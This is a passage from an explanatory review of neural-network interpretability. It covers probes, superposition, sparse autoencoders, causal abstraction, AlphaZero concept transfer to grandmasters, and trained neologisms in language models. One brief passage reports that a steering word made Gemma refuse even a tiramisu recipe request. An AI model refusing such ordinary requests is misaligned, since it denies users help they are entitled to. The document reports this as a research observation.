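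Later that year, Nanda and others found that linear probes had failed because researchers had labelled the squares as black or white, while the model represented them relative to the player about to move. When they relabelled the squares as "mine" or "yours", linear probes could read the board, and editing the model's activations along the probes' directions changed its moves to fit the edited position.

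## Why do human concepts and network representations fail to match?

The Othello network had information about the whole board, but in different terms from the ones researchers first tried. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors or increase its reward, and nothing in that process favours the categories people use. A network may store a human concept in a different form than researchers expect, or it may store a different concept. A probe can fail in either case, so the two are easy to confuse.

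### More concepts than dimensions

In the earlier example, two activations in the delivery robot's network carried two concepts, "has the key" and "carrying a parcel". Their directions were perpendicular, so a probe could read one without interference from the other. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If the network must also register that the alarm is on, it can spread three directions evenly across the plane, 120 degrees apart:

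key = (1, 0), parcel = (−0.5, 0.87), alarm = (−0.5, −0.87)

Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. Elhage and others studied superposition in small networks in 2022.

If the robot is only carrying a parcel, a probe with the key direction as its weights outputs 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although the parcel has nothing to do with the key.

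| What is true | Activations | Key reading | Parcel reading | Alarm reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| parcel | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| key and parcel | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| key, parcel and alarm | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interference is harmless when only one concept holds, since the network can set negative readings to zero. When the robot has both the key and a parcel, the reading for each concept is at half strength. When all three concepts hold, they cancel out, and no probe of any kind can distinguish that state from the one where none holds.

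Superposition therefore works well for concepts that rarely occur together, and it works better in larger layers. In a layer with 512 activations, two random directions typically interfere by about 0.04 rather than 0.5, so the layer can hold far more than 512 features if only a few are active at once.

The same interference affects interventions. Adding the key vector to the activations raises the key reading by 1 and lowers the parcel and alarm readings by 0.5 each. If the robot then enters an office it would normally avoid during an alarm, an engineer might conclude that it entered because it had the key, when the real cause was the weaker alarm reading. A planning model represents the three facts separately, so changing one does not change the others.

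### Concepts that need more than one direction

Using a concept vector assumes that the network encodes the concept as a direction, an idea that *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) calls the linear representation hypothesis. Some concepts need more than one direction. A robot's compass heading is circular, for example, so a network might store it in two activations, with (0, 1) for north, (1, 0) for east and (0, −1) for south. A probe can easily detect "facing north" from the second activation. But adding the north vector while the robot faces south moves the activations to (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no heading. To change the represented heading to north, an engineer has to add a vector that depends on the current heading, which from south is (0, 2), twice the north vector.

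Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite work by Engels and others showing that language models have features of this kind, which no single direction captures. Visual concepts typically take up two to four dimensions, according to research by Fel and others that Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) cite in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*

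A linear probe can still read such features if it uses enough dimensions. It fails on the codes that Csordás and others found in 2024 in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In those networks, the direction of a vector gives the symbol and its size gives the position. In a simplified version, an A in first place adds 1 along the A direction and an A in second place adds 0.1:

| Value along the A direction | A in second place? |
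|---|---|
| 0 | no |
| 0.1 | yes |
| 1 | no |
| 1.1 | yes |

The network has stored the sequence perfectly, but the yes and no answers alternate, so no single threshold separates them. It is unclear how often this happens in larger systems. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear representation that plays a causal role.

### Finer, coarser or absent

Training only forces a network to make distinctions that affect its results. If any key opens any door, a robot's network can treat all keys alike, but if each key opens only one door, the network may develop a detector for each key and none for keys in general. The concept "has a key" would then be too coarse to describe what the network detects, even though it is easy to recognise when the robot has a key.

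Researchers can measure how well a label fits one unit of an image network by comparing the parts of the image where the unit is active with the parts where the concept appears. The score is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together, so a perfect label scores 1. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) applied this score to 512 units of a network trained to recognise places. For each unit, a program searched for the best combination of up to three concepts, such as "(cat and white) or dog". With concepts that people had outlined by hand, the best labels scored an average of 0.22 for the units' weakest range of activations and 0.07 for the strongest.

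La Rosa and Gilpin's own method replaces the hand-drawn outlines with a model that can outline any concept the user names, at any level of detail. It scored 0.08 for the strongest activations. That test used the same list of concepts as before, so it doesn't show how much finer or coarser concepts would help. Besides granularity, low scores could also come from superposition, where a unit responds to several unrelated things, or from activity maps that are much blurrier than the picture.

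A unit can also respond to a concept's absence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) describe a simple mechanism in which the unit has a positive weight from a detector for one concept and a negative weight from a detector for another. The unit is therefore most active when the first concept is present and the second is absent. Their example is a network that recognises an Irish setter partly by its snout and feet, and partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts.

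To see how common such units are, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each unit most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In the image network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. The average fell to 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the unit least. The effect was also clear in a second network, but smaller in a third with a more recent design. The test shows that something in these patches suppresses the units, but people still have to work out what.

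Labels that contain "not" don't necessarily mean that the negated concept suppresses the filter. Mu and others labelled one filter "water or river, but not blue", where "not blue" only means that the filter's active areas don't overlap with blue ones. When Hesse and colleagues took labels of this type and pasted patches of the negated concept into images, activations fell no further than with random patches.

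Symbols can express absence, as "no skull on the left" does, but absence is hard to discover because a saliency map can only highlight what is in the picture. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. They penalised the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. When they then put patches on the malignant images instead, the network recognised only 17 per cent of them, because it still relied on the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer. Penalising that reliance as well raised the figure to 43 per cent.

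### A missing concept can distort the others

When a vocabulary lacks a concept, two states may have the same description but different outcomes. The missing concept can also make existing concepts appear to contradict each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who thinks the Earth is flat. This person describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles, and expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles. The person needs the concept of depth to reconcile the two distances.

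To detect this, the researchers compare the directions of two known concepts with a third direction found in the network. Each pair of directions has a positive or negative similarity. The three are frustrated if the sign for the two known concepts differs from the product of their signs with the third. In the example, the two distances are negatively related to each other and to depth. The three are frustrated because the product of the distances' two negative signs with depth is positive. The researchers give more weight to directions that affect the network's prediction. In their simulations, this weighted measure distinguished a round world from a flat one, but an ordinary similarity measure didn't.

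Frustration can also make a concept bottleneck less accurate. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever the sum of a known concept and a hidden one is positive. In the researchers' mathematical model, the best possible accuracy using only the known concept is

1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(S / N)

where S is the variance of the part of the sum that the known concept predicts, and N is the variance of the rest. Let the known concept have a variance of 1, and let N be 1.

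| When the known concept rises by 1, the hidden one on average | S | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| rises by 0.5 | 2.25 | 81% |
| stays the same | 1 | 75% |
| falls by 0.5 | 0.25 | 65% |

In the last row, the hidden concept cancels half of the known concept's effect. The researchers saw a similar drop in 600 simulated datasets. Bottleneck models were less accurate when the hidden concepts opposed the known ones than when they reinforced them, while unrestricted networks did about equally well in both cases.

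The evidence from real data is more limited. One test used sarcastic headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and intensity of sentiment as the hidden one. Another involved telling gulls from terns. In both, frustration fell when the researchers added the hidden concept to the model, but the drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) across ten training runs with overlapping data. The researchers also chose concepts they already knew were frustrated, so the tests don't show how often the measure would wrongly indicate a missing concept when the vocabulary is complete.

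### Recovering the network's own vocabulary

Instead of bringing concepts to the network, researchers can try to extract the ones it already has. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained for this purpose on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations, h, into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature:

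ĥ = Wz + b

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse, either by adding a penalty or by retaining only the k largest strengths. People or a language model then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

A sparse autoencoder for the robot's two activations could have three features, pointing in the key, parcel and alarm directions. But the pressure towards sparsity doesn't always favour these basic concepts. The activations for "key and parcel" are (0.5, 0.87), which is also at a distance of 1 from the origin. With a fourth feature in that direction, the autoencoder could represent the state with one active feature instead of two. If the robot often carries both objects, training may well produce this compound feature.

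The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many the researcher allows. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) recounts how a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger autoencoder. It also reports that some features in larger autoencoders combine several from smaller ones, so increasing the size does not only divide concepts more finely.

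The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on the random numbers that its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30 per cent of the features were the same across training runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations rather than a list of what the model uses.

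Later results are more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent appeared in at most 5 per cent of them. Deleting stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

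The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they filled much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. The compass example suggests why. One run might describe headings with three directions 120 degrees apart, starting from north, and another with three starting from south. Each direction would be 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5. None would count as a match, although both sets would describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, but they don't claim it explains every unstable feature.

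Stability also depends heavily on how many features are active at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders at each of three settings on a small language model. The share of stable features was 64 per cent with 64 active at a time, 56 per cent with 128, and only 3.4 per cent with 256, partly because most features at that setting had stopped responding to anything. All runs used the same data in the same order, which probably made the features easier to match.

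A feature with a sensible name may still be meaningless. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 network with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the resulting features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of the features could score highly.

Simpler methods have often outperformed sparse autoencoders when researchers already know which concept they want. In 2025, Wu and others found that simple baselines were better at steering language models, and researchers at Google DeepMind found that ordinary linear probes were better at detecting harmful requests. Neither comparison tests the main purpose of autoencoders, which is to find concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Even for that purpose, the features they find are incomplete. In the main GPT-2 setting, the features accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the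 remaining 11 per cent may matter to some decisions.

### Matching a whole algorithm

A list of features doesn't show how they combine to produce a decision. For that, researchers compare the network with a complete symbolic algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a symbol and changing its neural counterpart always lead to matching results. Write τ for the map that translates network states into symbols, and ω for the map that translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. Then every permitted change i must satisfy

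τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

Geiger and colleagues use a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm first decides whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compares the two results. Suppose a network receives each object as 0 or 1, computes the difference within each pair (ignoring the sign), and answers yes if the two differences are equal. To test the match, an engineer can run it on one input, replace its second difference with the one from another input, and let it finish:

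| Input | First pair | Second pair | Differences | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0, 1 | same | different | 0 and 1 | no |
| 1, 0 and 1, 1 | different | same | 1 and 0 | no |
| First input, with the second difference from the other | same | same | 0 and 0 | yes |

In the algorithm, changing the second pair from "different" to "same" also changes the answer to yes, so the results match. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the results match.

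Trained networks rarely keep one number for each symbol. When Geiger and others trained a network on this task, they found no match between the algorithm and groups of individual units. They found a match after rotating the activations, which describes them along new axes without losing information.

Other ways of redescribing activations can break the match with the algorithm. Suppose a layer of the robot's network has one number for "the door is locked" and another for "either the robot has the key or the door is locked, but not both". Together they determine whether the robot has the key, but no separate part of the layer represents "has the key". To remove the key, an engineer has to copy the first number into the second, so the right edit depends on whether the door is locked. Zaghw and colleagues prove that if each concept has its own block of numbers, redescribing the numbers within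 a block always preserves the match. A redescription that mixes blocks can preserve a particular match, but it always breaks at least one possible match.

### A match for every algorithm

The rotation in the equality task is a simple, linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions, when the permitted changes are values taken from runs on other inputs, as in the table above:

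- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough activations, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The map can work roughly like a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can label them with whatever values the algorithm would have at that point. If someone changes a value, the map can translate the new values back into activations that happen to produce the answer the algorithm requires. Such a map could appear to find the rule about locked doors in the robot that reaches towards yellow lamps, even though only the map contains that rule.

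Such maps can also be learned in practice. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues reached match rates above 80 per cent with untrained networks. They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task matched the models almost perfectly even when their weights were still random. This result is more worrying because the random networks can't perform the task and so don't meet the theorem's last condition.

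Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 raised this problem when they argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. Philosophers hoped to prevent this by requiring the right causal relations, but the theorem shows that causal relations alone are not enough.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep the definition. They argue that a match of this kind does let someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But it may lack explanatory value, because people usually want to predict what a system will do in new cases. For example, an explanation of how a child learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces should lead us to expect that the child can also compare pairs of arrows. A contrived map doesn't support such predictions. According to Geiger and colleagues, Huang and others found that locating variables with linear maps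 did help predict how language models would handle variations on a task, such as comparing prices in another currency.

Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their map for the "Juana" task worked on new sentences with familiar names, but its match rate was low on names that had not appeared in its training. The usual check on unseen examples of the same kind is therefore too easy, and researchers need to change something that shouldn't matter according to the algorithm.

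Another response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest language model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. But they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model answered correctly, so even a linear map can apparently learn some of the task. Linear maps would also miss codes like the one that stores position as size. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map may be. Testing on new kinds of input seems the better safeguard, since it doesn't require knowing in advance how the network stores information.

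### Approximation or convergence?

In 1988, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that symbolic rules can only approximate what a neural network does, much as Newton's laws approximate quantum mechanics. On this view, the exact account is in the activations, and better vocabularies will narrow the gap without closing it. The low overlap scores for image units and the channels in the Sokoban network that nobody could label both fit this view. The small network for the equality task is an exception because it matches its algorithm exactly, though a person designed that network.

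An approximate description can also be more useful than an exact one. Suppose a trained network solves the equality task except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. An exact algorithm would include that exception as another rule. A simpler algorithm without the exception mispredicts the network's output for that pair, but it lets an engineer say that the network misrepresents the pair, and suggests what to fix. Geiger and colleagues similarly note that many accounts of representation require that representations can be mistaken.

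Other researchers expect networks to become easier to describe as they improve, because good learners of the same world should arrive at the same concepts. In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. That same year, Lan and others found similar sets of features in sparse autoencoders trained on different language models, especially in the middle layers. The Sokoban networks are a small example of such agreement, since they independently developed the same mechanism for extending paths.

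*Contravariance Theory* (2026) seeks a mathematical basis for such agreement among networks that solve hard tasks in the simplest way. Networks that solve trivial problems in needlessly complicated ways can be exceptions. The paper rules some of these out and shows that the rest are rare but still possible. Its argument therefore depends on networks being close to minimal, which training doesn't guarantee.

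Lim and colleagues report that a 2026 reanalysis by Gröger and others weakens the case for convergence. After the measures of similarity were corrected, most of the apparent agreement in the overall layout of representations disappeared, but networks still matched in which inputs they placed close together. Two networks might both place a picture of a skull near other skulls, for example, but differ in where they place skulls relative to ladders or keys. In a possibly related result, Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in the same autoencoder were more likely to recur in other runs, although they had expected isolated features to be more stable. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts, but note that the neighbours in their study are features rather than inputs, so the parallel with the reanalysis is only an analogy.

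Agreement between networks doesn't show that their concepts match human ones. Two robots trained in the same building, for example, could both learn to reach towards the yellow lamp. AlphaZero's network is better evidence for convergence, because it was trained separately from people, without any human games, and still contained many human chess concepts. Even so, its concepts didn't always match the human ones exactly, as the probe for Stockfish's score showed.

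## Can people learn concepts that only the machine has?

Comparing AlphaZero's network with a list of human chess concepts can only find concepts on that list. McGrath and colleagues found many of them, but AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also have concepts that no player has. If it chooses a move because of one of these, familiar words will only approximate the reason, and a person has to learn the new concept to understand it.

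In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised its opponent, Lee Sedol, and the commentators with the 37th move of their second game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treat this well-known move as an example of knowledge that only the machine has. They searched AlphaZero for more such knowledge and tried to teach it to four of the world's best chess players.

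### Finding a concept without labels

To train a probe, someone has to label positions where the concept holds, and people can't do this for a concept they don't have. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. Before each move, AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations, which produces a preferred line of play and some weaker lines. If AlphaZero prefers a line because of a concept, that concept should be more strongly present in the activations along that line than in those along the weaker lines.

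For each concept, the researchers look for a vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t and j

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations at one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) is the same for a weaker line that branches off at move j. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, ignoring their signs. Minimising it pushes most entries to zero, which is meant to strip the concept of anything irrelevant. (As written, a vector of zeros would solve the problem, so a working version needs the preferred line to score higher by some margin.)

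Here is an example with two activations, one weaker line and a margin of 1. The solution is v = (0.5, 0).

| | Activations, preferred line | Activations, weaker line | Score, preferred line | Score, weaker line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| After two moves | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The second activation gets no weight because it is lower on the preferred line after one move and higher after two.

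Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

They chose positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the other. The difference between the versions should be something AlphaZero learned late in training. The researchers searched two late layers of the network, where positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than positions from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other).

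As with the horse probes, a few examples can't determine one direction among thousands of activations, so many of the vectors will apply only to the position they came from. The method therefore depends heavily on how it processes the vectors next.

### Teachable and new

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they take this to mean that one player can pass it to another, who can then use it on a new problem. They tested this on a machine before involving any people:

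1. They collected prototypes of the concept, which are other positions where the preferred line scores higher along v than a weaker one.
2. As a student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, saved during training. They used the latest version that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
3. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
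4. They tested it on the remaining prototypes, and compared it with a student that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. According to the article, this was due to the rule for choosing a student, so it doesn't mean that students tried and failed to learn that many. With the remaining concepts, the student made 50 passes through a small set of prototypes and reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

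The student trained on prototypes learned the concept faster than the one trained on random positions, but it also improved more on random positions. Training on prototypes apparently improved its chess in general, so a better score isn't necessarily due to the concept.

A teachable concept may still be one that people already know. To measure novelty, the researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then rebuilt the concept vector as well as possible from each set:

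novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of 10,000 concepts, about 240 would pass the teaching test and 175 would pass both tests.

The measure is objective, but it compares games rather than what people know. Grandmasters might understand an idea well but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent, and it would then wrongly look new. A concept could also wrongly look familiar if AlphaZero's network detected it in a position from a human game where neither player had noticed it.

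### Four grandmasters

All four participants were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and no two had the same concepts. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named a concept or showed which puzzles shared a concept.

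| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(For the last score, the published table has 7 of 15, which would be 47 per cent, but it gives the improvement as 6 points, which fits 7 of 16.)

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before the lesson and two of four after it. In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster had developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further, lets a black pawn chase it away, and retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, which makes up for the apparent waste of time. AlphaZero can later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a bad trade by the usual count of 9 points for 6. White is better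 after this trade only because the pawn has advanced, and would otherwise be lost.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares the sacrifice of a pawn near White's own king, where players normally want to keep their pawns. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as improving piece placement while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious why the two puzzles belong to the same concept.

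Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The article gives only the counts for those last five. A close look at a concept that a world champion failed to learn might have shown whether the concept was too hard, the examples were poor, or the vector didn't correspond to a single idea. These concepts are also hard to define. The article's opening example is an idea about manoeuvring pieces right across the board, and the researchers warn that any label for it would oversimplify it.

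### Did they learn the concepts?

The table contains few puzzles. For most of the grandmasters, one more correct answer would raise the score by 8 points. Together they went from 13 solved puzzles to 24, an average gain of 0.85 per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for 13 whole-number changes with that average, eight of them up and two down. The gain could still be significant, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11 per cent of the time.

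If the improvement is real, the grandmasters may have learned these particular concepts, or they may have learned that the puzzles had strange answers and stopped playing the natural move. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for non-obvious ideas. Still, an improvement that isn't specific to the concept taught is hard to dismiss, because lessons on one concept also helped the machine students with random positions.

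A control group could have distinguished between the two explanations. Other grandmasters could have spent the same time studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, then taken the same test. The study made a similar comparison for the machine students but not for the people. Since so few world champions are available for a control group, each participant could instead have taken a test on a concept they had not studied.

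"Correct" also meant matching AlphaZero's answer. AlphaZero is the stronger player, so this is a reasonable measure of good chess, but it is a weaker measure of whether someone has learned the concept, because the concept applied in every test puzzle. Someone who has learned a concept should also know when it doesn't apply. A fairer test would include similar-looking positions where the natural move is best, which a player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would get wrong.

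Researchers have used stricter comparisons outside chess. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes an experiment in which successive generations of people learned a task from earlier players. In some populations, the first generation to learn from others could learn from trained machines, while the control populations contained only people. The populations with machines earned more in that generation, and still did three generations later, when players no longer had direct contact with the machines. The strategy, which involved deliberately accepting losses, was new to the players, but some could describe it in words they already knew.

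*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to define ultra-strong machine learning. A weak learner improves its own predictions, a strong one also states what it has learned in symbols, and an ultra-strong one teaches people so well that they perform better than they could by themselves. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compares people who received explanations with people who studied the examples without them. For AlphaZero to count as ultra-strong, the grandmasters would have to beat equally strong players who had spent the same time on the puzzles without its solutions.

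### Coining a word

The grandmasters learned from examples and had no names for what they learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words, or neologisms, for such concepts. They think familiar labels encourage researchers to see human concepts in a network. For example, when researchers at OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it a sentiment neuron. A new word, such as "sentiment-M", would be a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

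One objection to new words is that a long description in existing words can express the same thing. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist, but point out that people would have to repeat it every time they referred to the concept. A single word is also easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They add that a new word has to refer to something just beyond what the learner already understands, which is why chess champions were good students for AlphaZero's concepts.

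The researchers tried the idea on Gemma, a language model that stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or part of a word it can read. They added an embedding for one new word, left everything else in the model fixed, and adjusted the new numbers until prompts containing the word produced the desired kind of answer.

Most of their words convey a human concept to the machine. For example, when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma usually picks 5 or 7, so 100 guesses have about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen target, compared with 69 per cent for ten random guesses. A new word for "diverse" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

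Another word, "good-M", was meant to teach people a concept from the model. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for "extremely good-M" answers, Gemma wrote effusive ones, which it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for "extremely not good-M" answers, it wrote ones that scored 3.2, and it could refuse even a request for a tiramisu recipe. A reader can learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low scores. However, the difference in scores is small, and the researchers didn't test whether the word helped anyone predict Gemma's ratings.

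### When the machine defines the word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, and asked the model what each word meant. They then replaced each word in the prompt with the model's description of it and checked whether the answers still changed in the same way. In the table, 0 per cent is the model's ordinary behaviour, and 100 per cent means its answers match the training examples.

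| What the prompt contained | Average over seven concepts |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description | 83% |
| The model's most common one-word synonym | 25% |

The long descriptions did well, though a stronger model wrote them from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. That model may sometimes have described the style of those answers rather than what Gemma said about the word.

This test can also approve a description that people would misunderstand, so descriptions intended for people have to be tested on people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median answer of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym. Because "lack" is an ordinary English word, a person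 who read it as an explanation would misunderstand it without realising.

The model can also produce words that nobody knows. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained a word for answers suited to children, and the model described such answers with invented words like "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the trained word, which had never appeared in the answers the model was given. If so, the invented words are not names for machine concepts.

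Their results also suggest that new words add little when an ordinary instruction works. The trained word moved the model 69 per cent of the way to the child-friendly examples, but a plain instruction moved it 86 per cent. When they used this word together with one for short answers, the figure fell to 23 per cent. Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations in their later paper, where they trained several words together, so whether words combine well may depend on how they are trained.

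The case for a new word is stronger when no obvious instruction describes the concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the word, and 28 per cent when given five examples in the prompt instead. People can use the word to request these answers, but the result doesn't show what the answers have in common.

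### Using a concept without defining it

The grandmasters, by contrast, may have been able to apply a concept themselves, but they had no word for it. Neither group of experiments shows a person who can both apply a concept and use a word to request or discuss it.

Being able to use a concept is valuable even if you can't define it. Most people can reliably recognise a dog but would struggle to define one. A grandmaster who has learned an AlphaZero concept can find better moves and anticipate some of AlphaZero's, which is a large part of what people want from an explanation.

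For a single move, familiar words may be enough. "The bishop lures the pawn forward, and that makes the queen sacrifice work" is a good explanation of the first puzzle. It contains no new concept, and anyone can check it by putting the pawn back. But it doesn't explain the quiet queen move in the other puzzle. People need the new concept to say what the two moves have in common and where else to expect something similar.

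When a machine's concept has no definition, it is hard to know whether a person has learned it or a similar one. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing this directly by showing the person new chess positions, asking whether the concept is present in each, and comparing the answers with the machine's. The concept should be present in about half of the positions, so that always answering "no" doesn't earn a high score.

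The same test could show whether two people have learned the same concept. If they disagree about many positions, a shared name for the concept would only hide the difference. Schut and colleagues' study can't be used for this comparison, because each grandmaster learned different concepts.

Even if players agreed with the vector, it might only capture a pattern that accompanies good moves rather than a concept AlphaZero uses. Researchers could test this by weakening the concept in AlphaZero's activations and asking players who had learned it to predict which of AlphaZero's moves would change.

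## Can language models supply accurate explanations in words?

The grandmasters had to work out AlphaZero's ideas from examples, because AlphaZero does not explain its moves. A language model can write a reason for any move in seconds, and the reason will usually sound sensible. When the model explains another system, such as a chess engine, it can draw only on the information about that system in its input and training. When it explains its own answer, the same network produces both the answer and the explanation. This makes the explanation seem more trustworthy, although the network may compute the two in quite different ways.

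### Testing a reason on new positions

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked eight language models why the chess engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each reason had to be a motif, which is a property of a position written as a short program that returns true or false. Examples are "Black has a pawn on d6" and "the player to move is ahead in material". Anyone can run the program on a new board to check whether the motif holds.

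The researchers took 100 positions from master games. Stockfish continued each one in several ways, starting with either its best move or a weaker one. For each original position, this produced 12 positive positions, where the best move's advantage remained, and 12 negative ones that followed the weaker move. A good motif is true of the positives and false of the negatives. The researchers showed the language model four of each and scored its motifs on the other eight of each.

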